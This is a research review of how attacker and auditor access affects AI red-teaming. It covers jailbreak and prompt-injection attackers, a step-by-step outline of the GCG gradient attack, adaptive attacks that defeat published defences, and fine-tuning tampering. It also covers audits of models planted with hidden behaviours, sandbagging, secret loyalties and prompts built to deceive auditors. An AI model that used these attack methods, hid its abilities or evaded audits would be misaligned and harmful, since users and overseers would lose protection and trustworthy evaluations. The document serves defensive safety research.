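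Against every target, the stronger attacker did better without the reasoning than the weaker attacker did with it. Raising the limit from 150 attempts to 320 also increased the success rate from 13% to 34% when Gemini 4 Argon attacked another copy of itself. A red team that had to choose between a better attacker and access to the reasoning should probably have chosen the better attacker. Kurakin and colleagues don't report results for the stronger attacker with the reasoning visible, so it's unclear whether the two gains would add up.

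In *AutoRAN*, Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with jailbreaks, using two commercial models and three sets of harmful requests. Their automated attacker succeeded on 92% to 100% of requests when the reasoning was visible. Hiding the reasoning lowered these rates by 2 to 6 points and raised the average number of attempts per success by 5% to 15%.

The reasoning could help only a little in that experiment because most attacks worked on the first attempt, before the attacker had seen any of it. On one set of 50 requests to OpenAI's o4-mini, 31 succeeded on the first attempt and 19 took longer. With the reasoning hidden, the attacker succeeded on two fewer requests, so even the harder ones usually didn't require it.

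*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI went further and trained an attacker that uses the reasoning of its target, the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser. The attacker is trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attacks. Before committing to an attack, it can try a draft in a simulator that returns the target's full reasoning and actions, then revise the draft and try again. OpenAI expects this to give its attacker an advantage over outsiders, who don't see the reasoning.

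The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. In one case, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. But the attacker also had extensive training and computing power, and OpenAI gives no results for a version without the reasoning, so it's unclear how much the reasoning helped. The other two experiments found small gains, but an attacker trained to use reasoning may benefit more than an untrained one.

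### Records of earlier attacks

Kurakin and colleagues also varied the information their attackers had about past successes. The attackers can start with a database of strategies, each with a short description and examples of attacks that worked. The researchers compared an empty database with one they had built by attacking an older Gemini model. In a third version, the database started empty and gained each new strategy that worked. The target was always Gemini 3.8 Flash, with a limit of 150 attempts per scenario.

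| Attacker | Empty database | Prepared database | Empty at first, then updated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9% | 27% | 39% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65% | 66% | 95% |

The prepared database added 18 points for the weaker attacker and only 1 for the stronger one, which could presumably come up with such strategies by itself. The updated database added 30 points for both. Its strategies had all worked against the current target, while those in the prepared database had worked against an older one. For the stronger attacker, recent experience with the target was worth far more than a stock of old attacks. (The attackers in the experiment on reasoning already had the prepared database, so the gains from seeing the reasoning came on top of it.)

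This suggests that the most useful records a developer can share with a red team are those of attacks that still work. But the 30-point gain counts scenarios, and a single reusable strategy could account for many of them. If the developer supplied that strategy, the red team would show how widely a known weakness applies but might not find a new one. An outsider can also build this kind of record by attacking the system, as these attackers did. Getting it from the developer saves the attempts needed for the first few successes.

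### Scores and token probabilities

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and then picking one. Some services show customers these probabilities, which can in principle greatly reduce the number of queries a tester needs. Suppose a model complies with one wording of a request 1% of the time and with another 2% of the time. A tester who sees only the replies needs about 2,300 replies to each wording to detect the difference reliably.[^power] If the first few tokens determine whether the model complies, a tester who sees their probabilities could compare the wordings after one query each. The reduction should be smaller for models that reason before they answer, because compliance then depends on reasoning that the model hasn't yet written.

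There is little direct evidence on how much attackers gain in practice. Xu and colleagues showed that a graded score can help a lot, but their score came from activations. Wallace and colleagues often show GPT-Red the target's token probabilities, and sometimes a full record of its actions, but they don't report an experiment that removes only the probabilities.

They do measure the value of feedback as a whole, by comparing two versions of an attacker with the same number of queries to the target. One made independent attempts, while the other saw the result of each attempt before making the next. The second version succeeded more often, and its lead was largest when both had many queries. But its feedback could include the target's actions, token probabilities and verdicts from judge models, so the benefit of each is unknown.

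In another of their experiments, GPT-5.5 did about as well as human red-teamers when it had to write an attack without querying the target, and much better when it could. Querying gave it both feedback and more than one try, so the gain can't be attributed to feedback alone.

Some useful scores require no inside access. Kurakin and colleagues' attackers get partial credit when the target calls the right tool with the wrong details, so they can track progress before they succeed. Anyone running their own copy of an agent can compute such a score from its visible actions, but the developer has to supply a filter's danger score. No experiment here compares attackers with and without a deployed filter's scores, so the 20-fold saving in the hypothetical example at the start has not been tested.

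### Which layer refused the request

A developer can also give testers a much simpler signal: whether a refusal came from the model or from one of the filters around it. In theory, this could help an attacker as much as coverage feedback helps a fuzzer, because the attacker could get past the layers one at a time. But that works only if changing the attack to get past one layer doesn't make it fail at another.

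McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, tested attacks on an open model with one filter for requests and another for replies. The best existing attack they tried never succeeded on a set of requests for severely harmful information. An attack developed with knowledge of which layer had blocked each attempt succeeded 71% of the time. Another, developed on a substitute system and then used on the target, succeeded 33% of the time.

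The 38-point difference doesn't isolate the value of the signal. The first attack took 507 hours of computing on a high-end chip and the second took 15, which favours the first. The 71% is also the result for the best of four versions. But the researchers saved time by testing parts of the second attack on the target's individual filters, which gave it some help a true outsider would lack. The layers also interfered with each other, because the additions that defeated the filters made the model itself less likely to give a useful harmful answer.

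### What outsiders can find out for themselves

When McKenzie and colleagues did their work, the interface for Claude Opus 4 showed users which component had blocked a request, and users of GPT-5 could infer it from indirect clues. An evaluator who received this signal from the developer would have had almost no advantage over an ordinary customer. The researchers recommend making all refusals look alike, so that only insiders would know which component had blocked a request.

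Outsiders can sometimes recover hidden reasoning too. In *EchoCoT*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to extract it through ordinary developer interfaces. For three open models, they could check the results against the original text. On their main test set, they recovered a nearly exact copy in 31% to 66% of cases, depending on the model. A copy counted as nearly exact if its length was within 10% of the original's and at least 90% of the tokens matched. They had no originals for five closed models from Google and Anthropic, but many of the extracted texts closely matched the lengths and summaries the companies reported.

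These were ordinary problems in mathematics, science and coding. A red team would want the reasoning behind a refusal, which may be easier or harder to extract. Outsiders can also lose this kind of access at any time. By August 2026, the affected companies had patched a different extraction method that other researchers had disclosed.

Qu and colleagues report a single system prompt leak, in which o4-mini revealed text that matched a publicly reported prompt. This shows that such leaks happen, but not how often attackers seeking a particular prompt succeed.

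If an outsider can extract a system prompt in a day, giving it to a red team saves about a day and reveals little that attackers couldn't learn themselves. Withholding it could make the test less realistic, since real attackers could get the prompt. Filter scores that outsiders can't recover might save the red team far more work, but failures found with them are weaker evidence of what a real attacker would find.

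Another advantage of a developer's copy is that the red team can trust it. Someone who extracts a system prompt or reasoning trace from a closed model usually can't check it against the original, and the experiments on names show that false details can be worse than none. For including the user's name to be better than leaving it out, an attacker would have to be about 99% sure of it on Debenedetti and colleagues' figures, but only 34% sure on Alizadeh and colleagues' figures.

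[^power]: This assumes a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

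## Automated attackers given gradients, weights or fine-tuning

An attacker who has a model's weights can use gradients to improve a prompt, or can change the model itself. In published experiments, changing the model has made much more difference.

### How a gradient attack on text works

Many gradient attacks on language models descend from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. GCG adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and keeps adjusting the string to make the model more likely to help. In outline:

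1. The attacker chooses a target, usually the opening words of a compliant reply, such as "Sure, here is".
2. The attacker computes the probability that the model would begin its reply with those words. This is the score to raise.
3. A gradient calculation estimates how the score would change for every possible replacement of every token in the string.
4. The attacker builds a batch of new strings from the most promising replacements, runs the model on each one and keeps the best.
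5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

Step 4 is necessary because tokens, unlike pixels, don't vary smoothly, so GCG has to test the gradient's estimates. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that GCG takes 500 rounds of 512 candidates each to produce a 20-token string. That is 256,000 runs of the model. Even so, if there are a million possible replacements, each round tests only about one in 2,000 of them.

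Converting tokens to text also creates a difficulty, because the same characters can split into tokens in several ways. A string that worked as one sequence of tokens may become a different sequence when an agent reads it in an email. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr therefore discarded any replacement that changed when they converted it to text and back (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026).

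The target words are also only a proxy for success. A model can begin with the agreeable opening and then refuse, as Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) point out in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*. The proxy is worse for agents, because a prompt injection succeeds only if the agent calls a particular tool with the correct details, and a general willingness to comply doesn't guarantee that (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026, *Learning to Inject*).

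### Gradients against language-model attackers

GCG's main competitors use a language model to write attacks in ordinary language. In PAIR, an attacker model reads the target's reply and revises its prompt. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) tries several revisions at a time and drops the unpromising ones. Both methods need access only to the target's replies.

GCG often did better in early comparisons. Many of these used HarmBench, a standard test of automated attacks that Mazeika and colleagues released in 2024. Nurlanov and colleagues collected figures from HarmBench and one other source, in which GCG succeeded 44% of the time on Llama 2, compared with 10% for PAIR and 7% for TAP. On Llama 3, however, PAIR succeeded 24% of the time and GCG 9%. Results also vary a lot between papers. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that GCG succeeded only 2% of the time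 on Llama 2 and needed orders of magnitude more queries than PAIR, which typically needed a few dozen.

More recently, Hofer and colleagues compared TAP and GCG on AgentDojo, using 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time and GCG 24.1%. They attribute the gap to GCG's instability under reasonable computing budgets. But TAP used GPT-5 to write its attacks, so the attacker without the weights had help from a far more capable model than the target. Hofer and colleagues also found that stronger attacker models write better injections.

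Gradients may be worth more to an attacker who lacks such a model. *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (2025) used Vicuna-7B, a small and dated model, as the attacker. Adding GCG to PAIR raised the success rate from 23% to 79% on Llama 3, from 44% to 78% on Vicuna-7B and from 9.4% to 24% on Llama-2-7B. Some of this gain probably came from the combined attack's extra search, and some may be judge error, which is a particular risk with gibberish strings.

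The cleanest test of whether gradients help comes from Nurlanov and colleagues. Their method replaces tokens at random and keeps whichever version most improves the score, so it needs the model's output probabilities but no gradients. With strings of the same length and a budget of 250,000 evaluations, the basic version succeeded on 42% (±4 points) of requests to Llama-2-7B, and the gradient-based GCG succeeded on 45% (±5 points). Any penalty for losing the gradient was too small to measure, although the theory of smooth problems predicts that the effort needed should increase greatly. A fuller version of the method reached 80%, but it also had many more chances to succeed, because it first tried 100 candidates on the model and had a classifier check the replies.

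Gradient attacks may have done poorly because researchers haven't designed them well. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents repeatedly rewrote gradient attacks and tested them with a fixed amount of computation. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The best existing method fooled it on 19 of 40 new requests about weapons of mass destruction, and the agents' best method fooled it on 32. The gradient methods that *Claudini* lists for this target had success rates from 30% to 80%, although all had the same access and computing budget. That range is more than twice the gap between TAP and GCG in Hofer and colleagues' experiment.

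Black-box methods vary just as widely in success rate. *PISmith* (2026) tested attackers on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. Three methods that use a language model to search for attacks succeeded on their first try 11% to 21% of the time, averaged over 13 benchmarks. An attacker trained with reinforcement learning succeeded 87% of the time. The result of comparing one white-box method with one black-box method therefore depends as much on which methods are chosen as on the value of access.

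Like Kurakin and colleagues' attackers, these black-box methods can produce their own graded scores. Hofer and colleagues had a language model rate each attempt from 1 to 10, and Chen and colleagues had a language model judge whether each new attempt looked more promising than the best so far. Some "black-box" attackers still see more than a real attacker would. For example, someone who plants instructions in an email usually can't read the agent's full reply to the email's recipient.

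The target's system prompt can also change the ranking of attacks. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept their attacks fixed and gave the target ordinary system prompts that described a personality. One such prompt raised the success rate of an attack based on token probabilities from 2% to 58% on Llama-2-7B. The same prompt added 4 points to the success rate of PAIR and none to that of AutoDAN, which the researchers class as a white-box attack.

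### Attacks adapted to twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues tested whether published defences could withstand attackers who adapt to them. They defined three levels of access: full access to the model's internals, queries that return output scores, and queries that return only text. Some attacks used gradients, reinforcement learning, or search guided by a language model, and people devised the others. The table gives the results of the automated attacks.

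| Type of defence | Defence | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% (search) |
| | RPO | 98% (reinforcement learning), 96% (gradients) |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% (reinforcement learning) |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 96% (search) |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% (search) |
| | PIGuard | 71% (search) |
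| Secret checks | Data Sentinel | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task (reinforcement learning) |
| | MELON | 95% (search) |

The designers of most of these defences had originally reported success rates near zero.

Nasr and colleagues used gradients against only one defence, where both attacks nearly always succeeded, so their results are little evidence of how much gradients help. They consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend the alternatives, but those also used inside information. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the methods section of each defence's paper, and often a score for how probable the target text was. The search attacker received the filters' confidence scores. The researchers did no matching runs without this information, so its value is unknown.

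The exception is MELON, which runs an agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool calls both times, they probably came from an attacker's instructions and not from the user. Against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, a search attacker told nothing about this method succeeded 76% of the time. When told exactly how MELON worked, the attacker quickly found injections that made the agent act differently in the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%. If the test used the paper's standard set of 80 scenarios, that is a difference of about 15 scenarios.

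Human attackers did best. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes, and they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls but didn't know which defences were active, if any. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios also used to test the search attack, which succeeded on 69% of them with up to 800 queries. That result compares a crowd with a single run of a program, and the gap was smaller for individuals. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, or about two more scenarios than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues still recommend that companies tell human red-teamers about every defence in the system.

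### A case where full knowledge barely helped

*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for models that accept images as well as text. The defence finds a direction in the model's activations that separates jailbreaks from refusals. When an image shifts the activations far enough in that direction, the defence removes the shift.

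The researchers attacked their own defence on an open model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. They used gradients to design a strip covering the top quarter of each image and tested it on 100 harmful examples. The attack succeeded 79.0% of the time without the defence and 12.0% with it. They then gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence, including the directions and the threshold that triggers it, and had it try to stay below the threshold. The success rates at three settings were 14.0%, 6.0% and 12.0%, so full knowledge added at most two successes in 100.

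But the strip was a weak attack. The images in this dataset already contained material that helps the harmful requests succeed. With no strip, requests across the dataset succeeded 84.9% of the time without the defence and 12.4% with it. Neither version of the strip seems to have added much, so the comparison can't show how much the same knowledge would help a better attacker. The 6.0% result also suggests that the informed attacker searched poorly, since it could have used the uninformed strip and succeeded 12.0% of the time. An independent team might do better, as Nasr and colleagues did against defences whose designers had reported similarly low figures.

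### Changing the model instead of the prompt

Tampering means changing the model itself, either by fine-tuning its weights or perturbing its activations while it runs. Fine-tuning can undo safety training or bring out abilities a model appears to lack.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared input attacks with tampering. They used eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget biology that could help someone build a weapon. Taking several versions from each method gave them 65 models. They attacked each model with five input attacks, including GCG and PAIR, and six kinds of tampering, then gave it a multiple-choice test on the biology. The original model scored 70%, and guessing would score about 25%. The table shows four of the eight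 methods.

| Unlearning method | Score before attack | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Tampering recovered most of the lost knowledge for every method except TAR, which had damaged the model so badly that it struggled to write fluently. Fine-tuning used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and a single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The most effective fine-tuning used biology papers, which could in principle have taught the models new facts, but so few examples probably couldn't account for such large gains.

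An evaluator might use tampering as an upper bound on what prompts could achieve. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. As a harder test, AISI contributed a private attack that most of the team couldn't see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. The bound usually held, but it isn't guaranteed. The 65 models are also weaker evidence than 65 independent models would be, because all came from one original model and most were successive versions from the same training runs.

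The bound can also be very loose. With representation rerouting, the best input attack gained 2 points, while tampering gained 40. The developer learns that the knowledge is still in the weights, but not whether any prompt could extract it. After tampering, every method except TAR scored between 57% and 71%, so the results don't distinguish much between them.

Milder forms of tampering were better for prediction, since perturbing activations, deleting some of the weights and fine-tuning on harmless text all tended to work best on the models most vulnerable to input attacks. When Che and colleagues added tampering results to a statistical model with four predictors, the correlation between its predictions and the results of the worst input attack rose from 0.77 to 0.83. Correlations with AISI's private attack were weaker. In a similar experiment with jailbreaks on nine models, they found no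 clear correlation between tampering and the standard input attacks, although tampering did correlate with a private attack carried out over several turns of conversation.

Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through an online interface. The customer supplies examples and can use the altered model, but never sees the weights. Che and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5. That model is now very old, and a developer can screen the examples or test the altered model before releasing it to the customer. But a red team with only a chat window would miss this route, which is open to ordinary customers.

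### Do real attackers compute gradients?

The main objection to this kind of testing, made in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese and colleagues, 2023), is that research on attacking machine learning often assumes sophisticated mathematics, while real attackers succeed with simple, inexpensive tricks. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, similarly reports that simple methods often work as well as gradients and that attackers can target weaknesses anywhere in a system, not just in the model. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 116 jailbreak attacks, likewise treat an attacker without access to the model's internals as the main threat to AI agents. The human contestants' success against Nasr and colleagues' defences also supports the objection.

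The objection doesn't apply to tampering with open models. Anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them, so a test that leaves out fine-tuning would be unrealistic. According to Che and colleagues, Meta's red-teaming before it released Llama 2 and Llama 3 reportedly didn't include tampering.

The evidence that attackers can develop an attack on an open model and transfer it to a closed one has become weaker. Nurlanov and colleagues report that GCG strings developed on open models succeeded 53.5% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 19.5% on GPT-4 Turbo and 12.5% on Gemini Pro 1.5. Their own method, which doesn't use gradients, reached 82.9%, 22.0% and 51.2% with up to 20 attempts per request. It could combine open models that split text into tokens differently, which is hard to do with gradients. But all three targets are old, and Hofer and colleagues found that attacks developed on small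 open models did not transfer to GPT-5. The procedure for finding attacks does seem to transfer. The agents in *Claudini* developed a gradient method on three small models, and it then succeeded every time against the much larger Meta-SecAlign-70B, compared with 82% for the best earlier method. An attacker would still need the larger model's weights to run it.

A thief could get those weights and fine-tune the model, not just prompt it, so a developer that wants to know how much harm a stolen model could do has to test it with fine-tuning. How much this testing matters depends on how likely theft is, which red-teaming experiments can't measure.

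The last reply is that a test should be harsher than the conditions it prepares for. Che and colleagues compare tampering to designing buildings to carry several times their expected load. The comparison is reasonable but incomplete, because engineers know how the test load relates to the real one. Nobody yet knows how much prompting effort corresponds to 16 steps of fine-tuning, so a closed model's failure on a tampering test doesn't show whether or when a new jailbreak will succeed against it.

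## Audits of models with planted flaws

Most automated attackers start with a goal, such as making a model comply with a particular request. An auditor may have no such goal, because the problem could be anything from flattery to deliberately poor performance in safety tests. Ordinary audits are also hard to score, because nobody knows how many flaws the auditor missed.

Planting a flaw in a model lets researchers score an audit, because they know what it should find. One team trains a hidden behaviour into the model, usually along with a tendency to deny it. A second team, which doesn't know what the behaviour is, investigates the model with a fixed budget and a fixed kind of access. Researchers can repeat the audit with different access to see how the detection rate changes. They can also measure the false-positive rate if some of the models have no planted flaw.

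Marks and colleagues ran an influential early game of this kind in 2025. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of four human teams detected the model's hidden aim of exploiting flaws in its training rewards. But people can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used an agent as the auditor, which let them repeat each audit many times.

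### Chat, prompting tools and white-box tools

Researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. These included inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a simpler method that taught evasive replies or a stronger one that also penalised confessions. The 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training gave 56 models.

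The auditor ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each configuration had 16 runs per model, or 896 in all.

| Tool added to chat | Successful runs |
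| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Prefilling means writing the first words of the target's reply. In user sampling, the target writes the user's next message, and in text completion, it continues plain text without a chat format. The agent gained nothing from these methods when it had to operate them itself, but it gained a lot when a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts, ran them and returned all the results.

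Researchers call all three methods black-box because they use only text input and output. An ordinary chat window doesn't offer them, though, so an outside auditor may have to ask the developer, who could provide them without sharing the weights.

The five white-box tools either changed the target's activations or translated them into something readable. Whether the tools helped depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the target.

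| Training material | Concealment training | Average change from white-box tools | Text completion with a helper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | Simpler | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) | 86.6% |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points | 82.6% |
| Conversations | Simpler | +0.9 points (33.5% to 34.4%) | Modest gain |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points | At most 2.1 points above chat alone |

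There are 14 models of each kind, so these gains and losses almost exactly cancel. Honesty steering lowers the white-box average. The other four white-box tools averaged about 39%, slightly better than chat alone but well below the prompting tools with a helper.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The token limit counted only what the agent wrote, but one call to the helper could return 100 replies from the target, so some of the helper's advantage may come from extra testing. Also, every model in the benchmark has a planted flaw and wrong guesses carry no penalty, so the benchmark measures how often an agent finds a flaw but not how often it would report one in a model that has none.

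### The tool-to-agent gap

Some tools produced good evidence, but the agent failed to turn it into a correct answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer several explanations.

In two-thirds of the runs where the agent had text completion without the helper, it never used the tool. Text completion reliably brings out some behaviours when a helper operates it, but the agent working alone succeeded on those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. When the agent used prefilling, it often supplied opening words that the target would probably have written anyway.

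Other tools distracted the agent. When it read Petri's reports, it questioned the target only about a third as often as an agent with chat alone, and in half of these runs it used its questions to test ideas from the reports, such as whether the target wanted to preserve itself. This made some behaviours easier to find and others harder. In 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, the agent discovered that a model deferred to users' mistakes, but in only 37 of 64, down from 60, did it discover a model's concern for animals. Honesty steering also misled the agent, because the steered models often admitted to bad aims they didn't have.

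Sometimes the agent saw the right evidence but didn't follow it up. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the answers to the tests into its code. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into readable features, found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and didn't look for the cheating.

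When the agent did follow up on such evidence, the gain could be large. It detected one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder. It succeeded in 14 runs with a different white-box tool, which describes activations in ordinary language, and in 15 with either of two prompting tools that used a helper. For a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, no white-box tool helped. User sampling with a helper revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model was trained, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

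These success rates therefore depend on both the auditor's access and its skill. The agent may have seen useful information in the activations and ignored it, so a low score for sparse autoencoders doesn't show that the activations contained little of it.

### Opening words against activations

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) made the auditor's job much simpler so that the auditor's skill would matter less. They trained models to use a secret while denying knowledge of it. The auditor, a language model smaller than the target, saw one exchange and the output of one tool, and knew in advance what kind of secret to look for.

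The table shows what happened when the exchange began with a direct question about the secret.

| Secret | Auditor's task | Prefilling or user sampling | Activation tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user's gender | Choose one of two | Over 90% success | Better than the exchange alone, worse than prefilling |
| An instruction encoded in the prompt | Five guesses | Over 90% success | Better than the exchange alone, worse than prefilling |
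| A particular word, such as "gold" | One guess | Largely ineffective | Largely ineffective |

The activation tools did worse partly because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, and its activations may then contain no trace of the secret. In ordinary conversations, where the model had to use the secret to reply, the activation tools helped with most of the tasks. An auditor with white-box access therefore still has to choose good questions. The failure on the secret word may be specific to that task, since the training had strongly suppressed the English word. Prefilling worked notably better when Cywiński and colleagues asked for the word in another language.

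Both kinds of evidence can mislead an auditor if the target has information about how the audit works. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception*, Daniels, Moodley and colleagues (2026) had a separate model write system prompts to help two of these secret-keeping models deceive a particular audit method. The auditor's accuracy fell in all six combinations of model and method, including two that used activations. In five of the six, the auditor stayed about as confident, so its confidence did not reveal the drop in accuracy.

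This test was harsh on the auditors because the model writing the prompts had 100 attempts per run and saw the results, whereas a deceptive model in a real audit would probably have to succeed without practice. The auditors also judged each exchange separately, so they couldn't look for inconsistencies between exchanges. An auditor with access to the system prompt would have seen the instructions to deceive, but Daniels and colleagues use the prompts as a stand-in for plans that a more capable model might form by itself, which no document would reveal.

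An earlier version of the model can be more useful than activations. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs a model and its predecessor on ordinary web text and lists the tokens that the newer version scores higher. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking might favour the word "cake" even in unrelated text. A GPT-5 agent that could query both versions identified the subject of the fine-tuning more accurately when it also had this list. The list was more useful than a comparison of the two models' activations, although it requires only grey-box access to both versions. On models with many planted biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of the biases.

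### Permission to train the model

Planted flaws also let researchers test whether auditors can detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities by performing worse than it can. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at AISI in which one team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged unless the prompt contained a kind of password. The other three did not sandbag, but two of them had odd habits meant to confuse the auditors.

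An auditing team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to study the models using prompts, transcripts and activations. They then had 80 more hours, during which they were allowed to fine-tune the models. To win, they had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to each of the two models that were sandbagging, and no more than 50% to each of the others.

| Model | Truth | Odds without training access | Odds with training access |
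| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Someone who had declared all five models sound would have got three right. After the first phase, the auditors even concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for release. (Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their odds to meet the thresholds for winning.)

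Cedar was hard to detect because its makers had trained it to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. Prompts meant to improve performance often helped models without planted flaws as much as models with them. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations, did better and correctly indicated deception in Cedar. But they also reacted to double negatives and repeated answer options, which the other team had trained into Baobab and Oak to trigger them. The auditors could see what was triggering the probes but had no good way to correct for it, and they didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

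The auditors used their training access to fine-tune a model on one correct solution to a task, then measured its performance on similar tasks. This restored Cedar's hidden performance, much as a single step of fine-tuning often restored "unlearned" knowledge in Che and colleagues' tampering experiments. The auditors ran out of time to try the method on Oak, but Taylor and colleagues confirmed after the game that it would also have raised Oak's score on hacking tasks by about 35 percentage points.

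Restoring performance is easier than proving that a model had hidden it. One example also improved Baobab by 10 points on difficult science questions, although Baobab wasn't hiding anything. Oak gained 35 points, far more than the 13 its password unlocked, so much of the gain was probably ordinary learning. This ambiguity matters to someone accusing a model of deception, but not to a developer who only wants to know the most a model can do.

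The change from one correct answer to two is weak evidence that training access helps. The auditors corrected two mistakes but made a new one, and they also had more time in the second phase. The results for individual methods are more persuasive, because they show which evidence distinguished Cedar from the sound models and why Oak escaped detection.

Fine-tuning can also reveal tendencies other than sandbagging. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) propose training a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while letting only a small share of its parameters change. A model that already has the tendency should pick it up faster than one that doesn't. They first tried ten black-box attacks on five models with planted behaviours and five matching controls, and none distinguished the two groups. When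 they fine-tuned 5% of the parameters, all five models with planted behaviours showed them more strongly than their controls did. The method also distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from the original model.

The auditor has to guess what the behaviour is to write the examples, but doesn't need to know what triggers it. The share of parameters trained also matters, because neither model learns anything if the share is too small, and both learn if all the parameters are trained. Kane and colleagues haven't yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

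### Knowing what to look for

An auditor can also get a hint about the flaw itself. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a secret loyalty to a particular politician in three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model. The models encouraged users with extreme views to act on them when doing so would benefit the politician, and otherwise behaved like normal assistants. Each model showed the loyalty in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it.

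Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five black-box methods, including direct questions and prefilling, at several levels of knowledge. The methods found nothing when the auditor knew only that models can have hidden aims, or only that they can have secret loyalties. They still found nothing when the auditor knew what kind of situation triggered the loyalty. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the most successful combination of method and model revealed the loyalty in 17% of replies.

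That figure counts individual replies, so it understates how useful the name was to an auditor. An auditor who ran all five methods on one model collected 150 replies. None of them revealed anything without the name, but between 5 and 9 did with it, depending on the size of the model, so an auditor who read them all would have had something to investigate in every case. The name was less useful against three other models, whose training data contained a smaller share of loyal conversations. It produced one revealing reply in 150 from each of two of these models and none from the third.

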